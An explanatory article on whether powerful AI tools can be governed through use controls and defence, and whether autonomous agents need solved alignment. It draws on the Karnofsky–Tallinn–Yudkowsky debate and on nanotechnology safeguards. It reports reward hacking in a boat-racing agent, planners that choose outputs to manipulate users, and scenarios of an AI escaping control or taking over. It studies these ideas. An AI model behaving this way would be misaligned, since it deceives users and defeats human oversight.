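# Governing powerful AI tools by use controls and defence, and whether autonomous systems need solved alignment

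## The question and what it depends on

The governance of powerful AI tools concerns whether societies can manage highly capable AI systems that have no goals of their own the way they manage explosives or pathogens, by limiting who may use them, punishing abuse and preparing for the attacks that get through. A related dispute is over what would make AI systems that do pursue goals safe. Many researchers hold that such systems will stay unsafe until their developers solve alignment, the problem of making those goals match what people want.

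Two hypothetical examples show how a tool differs from an autonomous system. In the first, a chemist asks a molecule-design program for a compound that binds to a certain protein. The program returns a structure and stops, and the chemist decides whether to make the compound. In the second, a company instructs a system to cure a disease. Without a person choosing each step, the system orders reagents, hires technicians, reads their results and switches to a better plan when the results are disappointing.

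Parts of the disease-curing system already exist. *Agentic AI Brings Bots to the Bench* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2026) describes Robin, a program from the startup FutureHouse that began with a general query about the causes of dry macular degeneration, an eye disease. Robin coordinates several AI agents that generate hypotheses, propose experiments and interpret the results. Other systems have done the hiring and buying. In Stockholm, the startup Andon Labs gave $21,000 to Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini model, and told it to run a profitable café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona advertised for staff on LinkedIn, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, while people made the sandwiches. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026)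 reports that Anthropic's model Claude managed the employees at a San Francisco store and dismissed one.

### Tools, oracles and agents

In this debate, a tool is a system that computes, predicts or makes something on request and does not select its outputs to bring about an outcome. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a much-discussed example, Google Maps, in a 2012 critique that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces in part. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can take it, or change the settings and look at another. The scores do not depend on whether the driver follows the advice, so nothing in the program favours a misleading answer.

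An agent pursues a goal by choosing actions for their expected effects on the world. The agent Mona ordered bread because a café without bread makes no profit. If one wholesaler refuses an order, an agent can look for another, whereas a tool would only return a list of wholesalers. Agency comes in degrees, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade it by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

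An oracle is a system whose only output is answers to questions. This definition specifies how the system affects the world, but not whether it has goals. An oracle with a preference about an election could pick the forecast most likely to swing it, while one without goals would report its estimate whatever the effect on the vote. Karnofsky complained that the writers he was answering pictured an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, which is different from a tool. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) similarly contrast older work on oracles, which tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, with their own aim of training a predictor that is unlikely to develop preferences.

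Whether a system has goals is also separate from how much it can do. Its affordances are the actions and channels through which it can affect the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A system can also have affordances without goals. If someone connects the molecule-design program to a synthesis machine, the program's errors can result in real chemicals. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "action amplification" for this effect in models that can operate other software, where a small misreading that would once have produced a wrong sentence can modify data or change permissions.

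### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses a system to cause, as when a poisoner asks the molecule-design program for a toxin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, defines it more narrowly, as harm that a user intends against the developer's wishes. That definition suits a company planning its own safeguards, but it leaves out misuse by a developer with bad intentions, or by a government that has taken over a developer. The broader sense is more useful here because part of the worry about tools is about their owners. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a powerful AI with no goals, but is concerned that even this could become a "tool of domination" without proper governance (Fortune, 2026).

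An accident is harm that nobody intends and that the system's aims do not explain. Mona, an AI agent, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the agent placed such orders because earlier ones had dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once, leaving it with no record of them. Shah and colleagues call this class of harm "mistakes". Their example is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

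Misalignment, by contrast, means that the system competently pursues aims its designers or users did not intend. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) quotes an illustration by the researcher Nate Soares in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. A small real case is a game-playing agent that learned to circle one spot on a boat-racing course, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, mentions it as one of a long list.

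Researchers draw the line between accident and misalignment differently. Suppose the makers of the molecule-design program had it rank candidates by how tightly they bind the protein, but forgot to account for toxicity, and the program returned a poison. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this misalignment, because the system worked as its makers designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what the makers intended. Shah and colleagues ask instead whether the system knew it was causing harm that the developer did not intend. They use "know" broadly enough to include even an instinctive bias, but a program that represents nothing about toxicity would still count as making a mistake.

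The example matters because a tool's ranking rule can be wrong in the same way as an agent's goal, even though a tool has no aims and so, strictly speaking, cannot be misaligned. An "alignment-type problem" is the problem of getting either a system's aims or the criterion by which it optimises its outputs to match what people want.

### Controls, deterrence and defence

Use controls limit who can use a system and for what purpose, and include monitoring. Shah and colleagues propose restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups, running classifiers that flag attempted abuse, and securing the trained model against theft, since a thief could run a private copy without the other two measures.

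Deterrence prevents an act by making the expected penalty larger than the expected gain. If an offender has a one-in-ten chance of being punished, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. Deterrence therefore requires an actor who weighs penalties and an authority that can find that actor.

Defence reduces the harm of an attack that controls and deterrence did not stop. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend mail filters, browser protections and user training against fraudulent emails written by AI, and they would screen purchases of materials to guard against biological weapons. How well this works depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to cause a harm with those needed to prevent or absorb it. Unlike deterrence, defence can work against runaway programs as well as criminals. A patched server, for example, resists both, so Narayanan and Kapoor count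 on the same defences against misalignment as against misuse.

### The optimistic claim

The optimistic claim is that people can govern powerful tools as they govern other dangerous technologies, and so do not have to solve alignment before they enjoy the benefits. Its supporters seldom set it out step by step. Taken apart, it needs five premises:

1. A tool's serious harms pass through people, who ask for its output and act on it.
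2. Use controls, deterrence and defence can hold those harms to a tolerable level.
3. People can have the capabilities they want from AI without building agents.
4. No alignment-type problem of similar size remains inside the tool.
5. People will not turn the tools into agents.

Controls and deterrence act on people, so it matters that harms pass through people. But both can fail to prevent a harm that does. The chemist who synthesises the badly ranked molecule has a licence, a clean record and good intentions. No vetting procedure would have stopped this chemist, and there was no crime to deter. Showing that there is always a human in the chain is therefore not enough, and the claim needs a separate premise about alignment-type problems.

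"Tolerable" is the least precise word in the list. Nobody expects controls to eliminate harm, and they have not done so for explosives or cars. A failure rate that a country could tolerate for email fraud would be ruinous if each failure were an engineered epidemic, so what counts as tolerable depends on how bad a single failure can be as well as how often failures happen. Shah and colleagues' strategy covers only what they call severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity".

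If harms do pass through people, the usual measures contain them and nothing like misalignment is hidden in the ranking rule, then a tool is governable for as long as it remains a tool, but this does not show that alignment can wait. If curing a disease turns out to require an agent, companies will want agents. A tool may also be easy to convert into an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe doing this by repeatedly asking the system what one should do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back what happened. A scaffold, which is ordinary code that repeatedly calls a model and carries out its proposals, can run that loop with no person in it. The argument that alignment can wait therefore also needs the premises that capability does not require agency and that tools will stay tools.

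### The contrary claim

The contrary claim is that autonomous systems need solved alignment. On this view, an agent that acts for long stretches without a person approving each step is not safe until its developers can reliably give it the aims they intend. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use "alignment" in the narrow technical sense, in which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Good behaviour in tests is not enough for alignment to count as solved, because an agent meets situations that its tests did not include.

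A stronger form of the claim that autonomous systems need solved alignment adds that trial and error will not solve it, and that these systems need formal and philosophical solutions first. The formal part would include a mathematical account of how an agent should choose, and of what keeps its goals fixed if it rewrites its own code. The philosophical part includes the question of which goals and values a system should have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung separate this from the technical question of how to instil them.

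One can accept the contrary claim but reject the stronger form. Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a severe risk that needs dedicated work, but they focus mostly on measures that fit current training methods because they doubt that approaches with firmer theoretical guarantees will be ready in time.

The optimistic claim is about tools and the contrary claim is about agents, so the two are compatible. A government could act on both by licensing molecule-design programs as it licenses dangerous chemicals, while forbidding autonomous disease-curing systems until alignment is solved. The claims would conflict if one of the premises separating tools from agents failed. If useful capability requires agency, or if tools soon become agents, a policy for tools alone would cover a shrinking share of the systems in use. If tools have alignment problems too, there would no longer be grounds to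 exempt them from the requirement to solve alignment first.

Use controls would still be needed even if alignment were solved. An agent that faithfully does what its operator wants is more useful to a malicious operator than one that does not. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that both misaligned and aligned systems of superhuman ability threaten catastrophe, the aligned ones through misuse. The claim that autonomous systems need solved alignment therefore does not imply that solving alignment would be enough.

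The best-known participants combine the two claims differently. Karnofsky held in 2012 that general AI running as a tool would be far safer than an agent and should be the default picture of how such AI will work. He was criticising the work of the Singularity Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that agents need alignment solved in the strong, formal sense. Yudkowsky denies that tools are exempt, holding that a superhuman question-answering system would raise many of the same design problems. Narayanan and Kapoor take nearly the opposite position. They hold that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk.

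Bengio accepts both claims. He is scientific director of LawZero, a research organisation that describes the system it wants to build as "a scientist, not an agent". Bengio and colleagues state in their 2026 paper that their safety argument does not cover people who put an honest predictor to harmful use. The 2025 paper calls for technical, security and legal measures against such people, and says that humanity should either not build superintelligent agents or first find a way to make them safe by design.

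K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who studied molecular manufacturing before AI, argues that a broad range of AI services can provide superintelligent-level abilities and that risky general-purpose agents are optional. Drexler writes that "it would be wise to avoid" such agents until someone has solved the general problem of value alignment.

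## Molecular manufacturing as an earlier test case

Drexler worked on a version of this problem decades before he wrote about AI services. Molecular manufacturing is a proposed technology in which microscopic machines build products molecule by molecule, perhaps including copies of themselves. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) called these machines assemblers. Assemblers would have enormous power to make things but no goals, so people who worried about them had to ask how to govern powerful but mindless automation.

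Nobody has built such a system, so the safety proposals for it remain untested. Scientists also dispute whether it is possible. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists the physicist Richard Jones, the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley and the Royal Society among Drexler's critics. Drexler told the organisation that the criticisms rest on misunderstandings, and that his proposal does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. The debate is still useful because its participants described specific measures whose assumptions can be checked.

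### From runaway replication to cheap weapons

The first fear was of machines that copy themselves without limit. Drexler illustrated it with an assembler that takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself. The two machines then build two more, and after ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are about 69 billion. They would outweigh the Earth in under two days if they did not run out of raw material first. This "grey goo" scenario could happen without malice or intelligence if a machine escaped and could get materials and energy from its surroundings.

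In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway replicators had hampered public debate and diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published the same year, he and Chris Phoenix judged that a runaway replicator would be very difficult to build and that few people would have a reason to try. They thought weapons would be easier to make and would attract more investment.

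*War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes how an arms race could start. A country that makes all its own goods by molecular manufacturing has less reason to stay on good terms with its trading partners, and it can use the same factories to design, test and cheaply stockpile weapons of any size. According to the essay, a stable balance like that of the Cold War is unlikely to follow. Mark Gubrud gives one reason in a paper archived by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. Deterrence requires each side to be confident that it could strike back, and secret, untested, fast-changing arsenals would undermine that confidence.

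The early safety proposals had to address both weapons and grey goo. Controls on use could apply to the people who make and use weapons, but grey goo, once loose, would need no further human decision to keep spreading.

### Building limits into the machines

Drexler's sealed assembler laboratory takes advantage of the machines' tiny size. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains that one cubic micron has room for millions of components, so a few cubic microns would make a large laboratory. A wall one centimetre thick around a micron-sized device is like a wall kilometres thick around a person, and a spark of static electricity could incinerate the device. A researcher could send in any design, have the assemblers build it and watch the results, but only information could come out. Outside the laboratories, people would use limited assemblers, which could make only certain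 products.

Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) traces the discussion of safeguards from Drexler's book to later lists of rules. The best known, the Foresight Institute guidelines, came out of a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, that Drexler attended. The June 2000 guidelines state that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and they list ways to prevent it. One is to make the machines depend on a "vitamin", an ingredient that does not exist in nature, so that an escaped machine stops when its supply runs out. Another is to have them wait for broadcast instructions, so that the operator can halt replication by switching off the transmitter. A machine that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole design, which prevents mutation.

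Under the guidelines, only responsible developers who have agreed to the rules should receive the manufacturing systems, but anyone may have the finished products unless these threaten global security. Replication systems should keep audit trails. Legal liability and criminal prosecution add deterrence.

Others called for a halt to the technology. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) lists among them the computer scientist Bill Joy, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, a later version of the rules, Jacobstein (2006) replies that a ban that is 99.99% effective could leave development to the 0.01% who evade it. (Joy still contributed to the guidelines, suggesting that developers be required to carry insurance.) Jacobstein's objection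 to a ban also applies to the guidelines, and he concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could circumvent most rules and embedded controls.

Phoenix and Drexler argued in a 2004 paper that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. Jacobstein, who adopted the argument, defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions to build another like itself. A factory can divide up this work. Fixed machines make tiny blocks, larger machines join the blocks into parts, and the parts move up the line until they form a product big enough to hold. A machine removed from the line would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". The factory could still make the parts of a second factory, so capacity could double repeatedly, but the machines could not move about, feed on natural materials or evolve.

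This is a stronger kind of safety than a wall or a vitamin, because there is no dangerous ability to hold back. Drexler would later defend a similar premise about AI, that people can have the capabilities they want without building agents. The weakness is similar too. Jacobstein thinks that terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, engineer an autonomous replicator on purpose, and a well-designed factory elsewhere would not stop them. Phoenix and Drexler therefore wanted to ban building anything that resembled such a replicator.

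### Active shields

Drexler proposed active shields to defend against attacks that get past the controls. A shield is a network of devices, in place before an attack, that detects hostile machines and acts against them. Jacobstein compares it to an immune system and to antivirus software, and expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other. An attacker might also reprogram a shield to attack what it protects, much as the immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease.

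Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, propose a shield whose devices also watch one another and act at once against any that malfunction. They would publish the design, so that no country had to trust another's engineers, and have all countries switch it on together. Engineers can simulate molecular machines before they can build them, which should leave time to design the shield in advance. But each country would also learn from the same simulations how to build weapons. Whoever could build them first would have an opportunity to strike, and a country that wanted peace might strike out of fear that a rival was about to. Peterson and colleagues write that they "see no simple answer to this challenge."

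Yudkowsky (2008) is more pessimistic about shields. In his chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, he argues that a weapon usually takes less sophistication than the defence against it. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and armies used smallpox before anyone had a vaccine. These examples show that defence often arrives late, but not that it must. The outcome for molecular weapons would depend on an offence-defence balance that nobody can yet measure.

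None of these proposals needs a theory of human values. Designing a sealed laboratory requires knowing what a micron-sized device can cut through, designing a vitamin requires knowing which compounds do not occur in nature, and access rules require a list of approved developers. The shield comes closest to needing one, because it would have to act faster than people could confer, using a built-in rule for what counts as an attack. If the rule were wrong, the shield might destroy a harmless medical device. This resembles an alignment problem, even though the shield has no mind, but "stop machines that copy themselves without permission" is far easier to specify than "do what is good for people".

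### What there is to control

Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling fissile material, which is scarce. Nuclear weapons work is also comparatively easy to see because, as Peterson and colleagues note, it involves large objects and even satellites provide useful data. Molecular manufacturing would be harder to control because it could run on carbon, which is abundant, and a weapons programme could fit in a small laboratory. They estimate that detecting such a programme would take roughly the monitoring of a pervasive surveillance state. They point out that existing surveillance has not stopped even the illegal drug trade, which is large and moves a great deal of money.

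To avoid such a state, they suggest automated monitors that reveal nothing to any human unless the data meet criteria agreed in advance. An early experiment was the US National Security Agency's ThinThread, which encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked those protections.

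Because an assembler factory is a physical object, its maker can choose who receives one, fit it with locks and refuse to supply the "vitamin", an ingredient the factory needs but cannot make. These controls would be strongest while few factories existed, and would weaken once someone had an unrestricted factory that could build others.

Software starts out in roughly that position. Copying a program uses no scarce material and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft, and the stolen copy is outside the owner's controls. The closest equivalent to broadcast control is for a company to keep an AI model on its own computers and answer requests over a network, which lets it refuse a user or switch the model off. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, is more like an assembler that carries its own blueprint. Large models do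 need a lot of computing hardware, a physical resource that present-day access rules can target.

The historical precedents are mixed. Jacobstein cites the 1970s US guidelines on recombinant DNA, under which privately funded researchers kept submitting their experiments for review although they did not have to. He also says that the treaty against biological weapons "was being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry". In his view, controls on nuclear weapons have been partly effective, but the raw materials for those weapons were not widely available. The DNA case suggests that voluntary rules can work among researchers who want to be safe, but it offers little guidance on how to stop a government that wants a weapon. Assemblers and software both look harder to keep from such a government than uranium.

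### When the hazard can think

The safety measures built into assemblers are designed for a hazard that does not look for a way around them. An assembler stops when it runs out of the vitamin it needs, but a sufficiently intelligent system with goals might find a substitute or persuade someone to supply more. Yudkowsky argues that AI does not belong on the same graph as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy, because intelligence produces such technologies. He writes that "sufficiently tall skyscrapers don't potentially start doing their own engineering." In his chapter, he imagines an AI that solves the protein folding problem, orders custom proteins by courier and uses them to make molecular machinery within about a week.

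Yudkowsky presents this scenario as something he imagined. Part of it has since come true, as DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the structures of most proteins well, but no takeover followed. This is only weak evidence against the scenario, because designing working machinery is harder than predicting a structure and because AlphaFold is a tool rather than an autonomous system.

Yudkowsky's chapter also sorts strategies by how much cooperation they need. A local strategy succeeds if one group carries it out, a majoritarian one needs most people to cooperate, and a unanimous one fails if anybody defects. Ordinary law enforcement is majoritarian, and it works because a single criminal cannot destroy the world. If one defector could, limits on everyone else's machines would not help unless those machines could still stop the defector. Yudkowsky makes this point about AIs that stay below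 a fixed level of ability, but it applies equally to limited assemblers.

Yudkowsky concludes that the best plan is a local one, in which somebody first builds a reliably friendly AI, which then helps with nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, an undated blog post, expresses a similar hope. Critics of technology compare new powers to loaded guns in the hands of children, and the post replies that with AI "we can give them … an adult". The AI would need good judgement to fill that role, so this way of governing dangerous tools depends on solving alignment. Yudkowsky also prefers his plan because he expects sharp jumps in intelligence, though he admits he has no precise calculation to support this.

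Peterson and colleagues would rather extend decentralised defence to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds humans at all intellectual tasks, than search for the right goal to give it. They object that this search puts philosophical questions that have divided people for thousands of years "between humanity and safety". In their view, civilisation is already a superintelligence. It contains companies and states far more capable than any individual, and it serves human interests tolerably well without a single goal because its members mostly deal with one another voluntarily. They therefore want many AGIs with different owners and purposes, none strong enough to dominate. Their model is the US Constitution, whose framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than design an ideal ruler.

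The AGIs would have to be unable to break into the computers they run on or any others they interact with. The authors make the good point that a valid mathematical proof of security holds however intelligent the attacker is. Their example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has such a proof. They acknowledge that the proof assumes the hardware works as specified. They also report that companies seldom adopt a security mechanism that costs even 3% more, and they doubt that a major attack would change this. They find it implausible that operators would be gullible enough to let an AGI talk them into releasing it, but they cannot rule it out.

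The plan has a larger gap, which is its reliance on AGIs being non-coercive. Peterson and colleagues agree that a sudden takeover by one system is more likely than a gradual transition. They answer that anyone able to give that system the right goal could instead prevent it from taking over and have it deployed widely as many "non-coercive entities". But making an AGI reliably non-coercive is itself an alignment-type problem, though a narrower one than defining the human good. Companies and states also consist of people and need their work, whereas Peterson and colleagues expect human skills to lose nearly all their economic value once AGI arrives. They therefore propose giving everyone alive a share of the unclaimed resources of space to trade with. Those shares would protect people only as long as the AGIs respected property rights.

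## What separates a tool from an agent

Nobody needed to work out whether an assembler had goals. With software this is harder to settle, because a program that draws up plans does most of the same work as one that carries them out. In an exchange of emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued over where the difference lies. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, thought the Singularity Institute's work on safe agents was urgent. Karnofsky thought a planner that only reports would make that work unnecessary, and he outlined one in a few lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program. Simplified and with the names changed, it runs:

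```
score = build_score(request)
best = none
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) is the highest so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

### One word in the last line

The opening line turns the user's request into a scoring rule, which requires a human-level understanding of what the user means. For each possible action, the loop uses `predict` to estimate what would happen if somebody took it, then scores that outcome and stores the action if its score is the highest so far. The last line displays the best action in steps, with forecasts for different times and conditions, so that the user can add a constraint and run the program again. Karnofsky thought that only `predict` had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

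In his 2012 critique, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ in one step. Both calculate the best action, but the tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent executes the action. Programmers can choose which kind to build wherever they can separate calculating from executing. The tool also works from a fixed set of data. It can recommend collecting more if that would help, though Karnofsky would allow it a few simple actions approved in advance, such as querying an online service.

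Suppose a district health office asks such a planner how to reduce malaria, and the planner scores each plan by the share of cases it would prevent. Handing out bed nets scores 0.70. Draining the ponds where mosquitoes breed scores 0.85. Spraying a strong insecticide scores 0.90, but it would also kill the fish that local people eat, which the score doesn't measure. The program keeps the highest-scoring plan it finds, so it reports the spraying. An official who knows about the fish might reject that plan and drain the ponds instead. If a programmer changes `report` to `execute` and gives the program a budget and a way to place orders, the spraying can start before anyone has read the plan.

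Spraying already ranked first in the version that only reports, because the scoring rule gave the fish no weight, so the change of word did not cause the error. If the office subtracts 0.25 for the loss of the fishery, spraying falls to 0.65 and draining the ponds ranks first in both versions. Reporting gives somebody a chance to catch the mistake, and that chance depends on what the report displays. The `predict` function may have forecast the dead fish correctly, but the official will not learn of them from a display that covers only malaria.

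### What the prediction function has to contain

Tallinn said his worry was the `predict` function. It has to forecast anything a user might ask about, so a designer can hide every unsolved problem inside it, which is why he called it "a rug". As a test, he proposed that anyone who believes they have designed a safe oracle ask it an extremely hard mathematical question, then explain what guarantees that its effort to answer will have no harmful side effects, such as taking over more computers to finish the calculation.

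Karnofsky replied that comparing actions requires estimating the consequences of each without performing it, which people do all the time. He pictured `predict` as a formula that turns data into a forecast, and he saw no point at which it would interfere with the world. He thought Tallinn's worry made sense only for a program designed to rewrite its own code or gather its own data.

Karnofsky is right about the code as written, since nothing in the loop lets `predict` acquire hardware. But the code does not specify how `predict` works. Karnofsky expected people to work out how the human brain makes predictions and then run that method on faster machines. Developers of language models have instead trained their predictors, so they cannot tell from the code what their systems compute.

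Yudkowsky replied to the critique in 2012 and objected, among other things, to the loop, because no program can examine every possible action. With ten choices at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Even Google Maps does not score every route. A real planner has to search selectively, so its answer depends on which plans the search tends to generate as well as on the scoring rule. In the malaria case, it might never generate a combination of nets and drainage that beats all three plans it scored.

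Yudkowsky has a more fundamental objection to `report`. To make the harmless-sounding instruction "describe the plan to the user" precise, a programmer might have to write something like "model the user, predict what the user will believe after each possible explanation, and choose the explanation that brings those beliefs closest to the truth". Such a function works like an agent because it chooses words for their effect on a person. A fixed display like a route map avoids the problem, but it can explain only simple plans.

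Including the user's reaction in the score can make the program more harmful. In an example that Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program displays a message that the case is hopeless, and the patient gives up and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The program only displayed text, but it selected that text based on what the patient would do after reading it.

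A commenter on Karnofsky's critique pointed out that the `predict` function could forecast either what would happen if people carried out a plan or what would happen if the program displayed it. In the second case, a plan can score well because of how people react to seeing it, even if nobody follows it. A program that never executes anything may therefore still be an agent. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents works only if `predict` ignores the effects of the program's own output.

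### What a person can check

Karnofsky's planner is safer than an agent to the extent that its user can find the mistakes in a plan. Yudkowsky doubted that users could find them in the plans that matter most. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move was a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence because the resulting protein would cure cancer, no one could tell by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as claimed.

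People can check some answers without following the reasoning, though. Yudkowsky mentions that researchers needed decades to find a way of solving any Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves, but anyone can confirm a particular solution by turning the cube. A laboratory can likewise make a little of the protein and test it. Review is much weaker when the effects are slow, spread over many people or hard to reverse, as with a new insecticide in a river. So the protection Karnofsky expects from reporting varies with the question, even for the same program.

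Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that nearly all existing software can run as a tool. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, and a car's stability control applies the brakes without the driver's. Programmers could make such systems wait for approval, but the delay would make stability control useless.

Tallinn and Karnofsky still disagreed widely at the end of their email exchange. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's view as at least 99% confidence in three things together: that the first AGI would be a planner of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn gave the combination less than 10% just because so much had to go right, and probably less than 1% once he considered other evidence. (If three independent conditions each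 have a 90% chance, all of them hold only about 73% of the time.) But they agreed about the danger of misuse. Karnofsky called the planner "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted.

### Three pillars of agency

Changing `report` to `execute` changes what a program can do in the world but not its intelligence or its scoring rule. Bengio and colleagues (2025) treat these as three separate "pillars of agency": intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (what the program can do in the world), and goal-directedness. Each is a matter of degree.

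By one definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program that favours winning over losing meets this definition. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities does not, but it would acquire a preference if its makers gave one answer double weight. If they did this for "tumour" in a cancer-screening program, a scan with a 40% chance of showing a tumour would come out at about 57%. Doctors might want that bias, because missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm, but someone would have to add it deliberately.

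According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to pose the dangers of a runaway agent, so removing any one of these three pillars would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A self-driving system can pursue a goal and act on the road, but it may be safe enough if it only knows about driving. A highly intelligent system would be harmless if it had no way to act.

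The pillars come in degrees, so "removing" one in practice means reducing it, and nobody has shown how much reduction is enough. The 2025 paper acknowledges that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who read its output. Bengio and colleagues also restrict affordances in Scientist AI, their proposed goal-free predictor, because they argue that a safety design needs redundancy.

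The malaria planner shows why a single label can mislead. It is quite intelligent but has few affordances. It favours some outcomes over others, but only until it finishes the request. Bengio and colleagues hold that goal-directedness needs a persistent state that tracks what the system is pursuing. On their account, connecting the planner to a purchasing system immediately increases its affordances, and putting it in a scaffold that keeps the same objective also gives it something like a lasting goal.

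### Would it act differently if the world did?

The pillars do not provide a test that an outsider could run on an unfamiliar system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers one based on cause and effect. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, even if it fits exactly, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

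The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, left becomes the better choice, with a 0.70 chance. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to left is an agent under this definition, and one that keeps choosing right is following a habit.

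The same reasoning can separate a route planner from an agent that looks like one. Suppose drivers began to do the opposite of whatever the program advised. An ordinary route planner would still display the fastest route. An agent that aimed to get drivers home quickly, and had information about how they responded, would display a bad route. The difference is that the agent adapts to the effects of its own output. Changing recommendations when a road closes does not make a planner an agent, because the closure changes which route is fastest.

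Whether something counts as an agent can also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. An existing thermostat would not count, because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together would count, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The finished program does not adapt, but the training process would have produced a different program in a different environment. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

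Language models complicate this because developers can tell them about a change in plain words. If a model that operates a computer reads that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it can choose another command without retraining. Such a model passes the test in use as well as in training, at least for changes it understands.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

A yes-or-no test does not capture degrees of goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

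To calculate the score, a researcher picks a possible goal and builds a set of models of how something with that goal would act, covering every level of competence from hopeless to perfect. Each model is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal and the competence. The researcher then finds the model that best predicts the system's real choices and compares it with blind guessing:

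*goal-directedness = the maximum, over all models m, of the average of Σ [ log m(choice | situation) − log(1/n) ]*

Here *m(choice | situation)* is the probability the model assigns to the choice the system actually makes, *n* is the number of options, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions.

If a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, the best model predicts an 80% chance that it will. Using natural logarithms, the average log probability that model gives the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing between the two directions gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. So does one that always runs away, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores zero.

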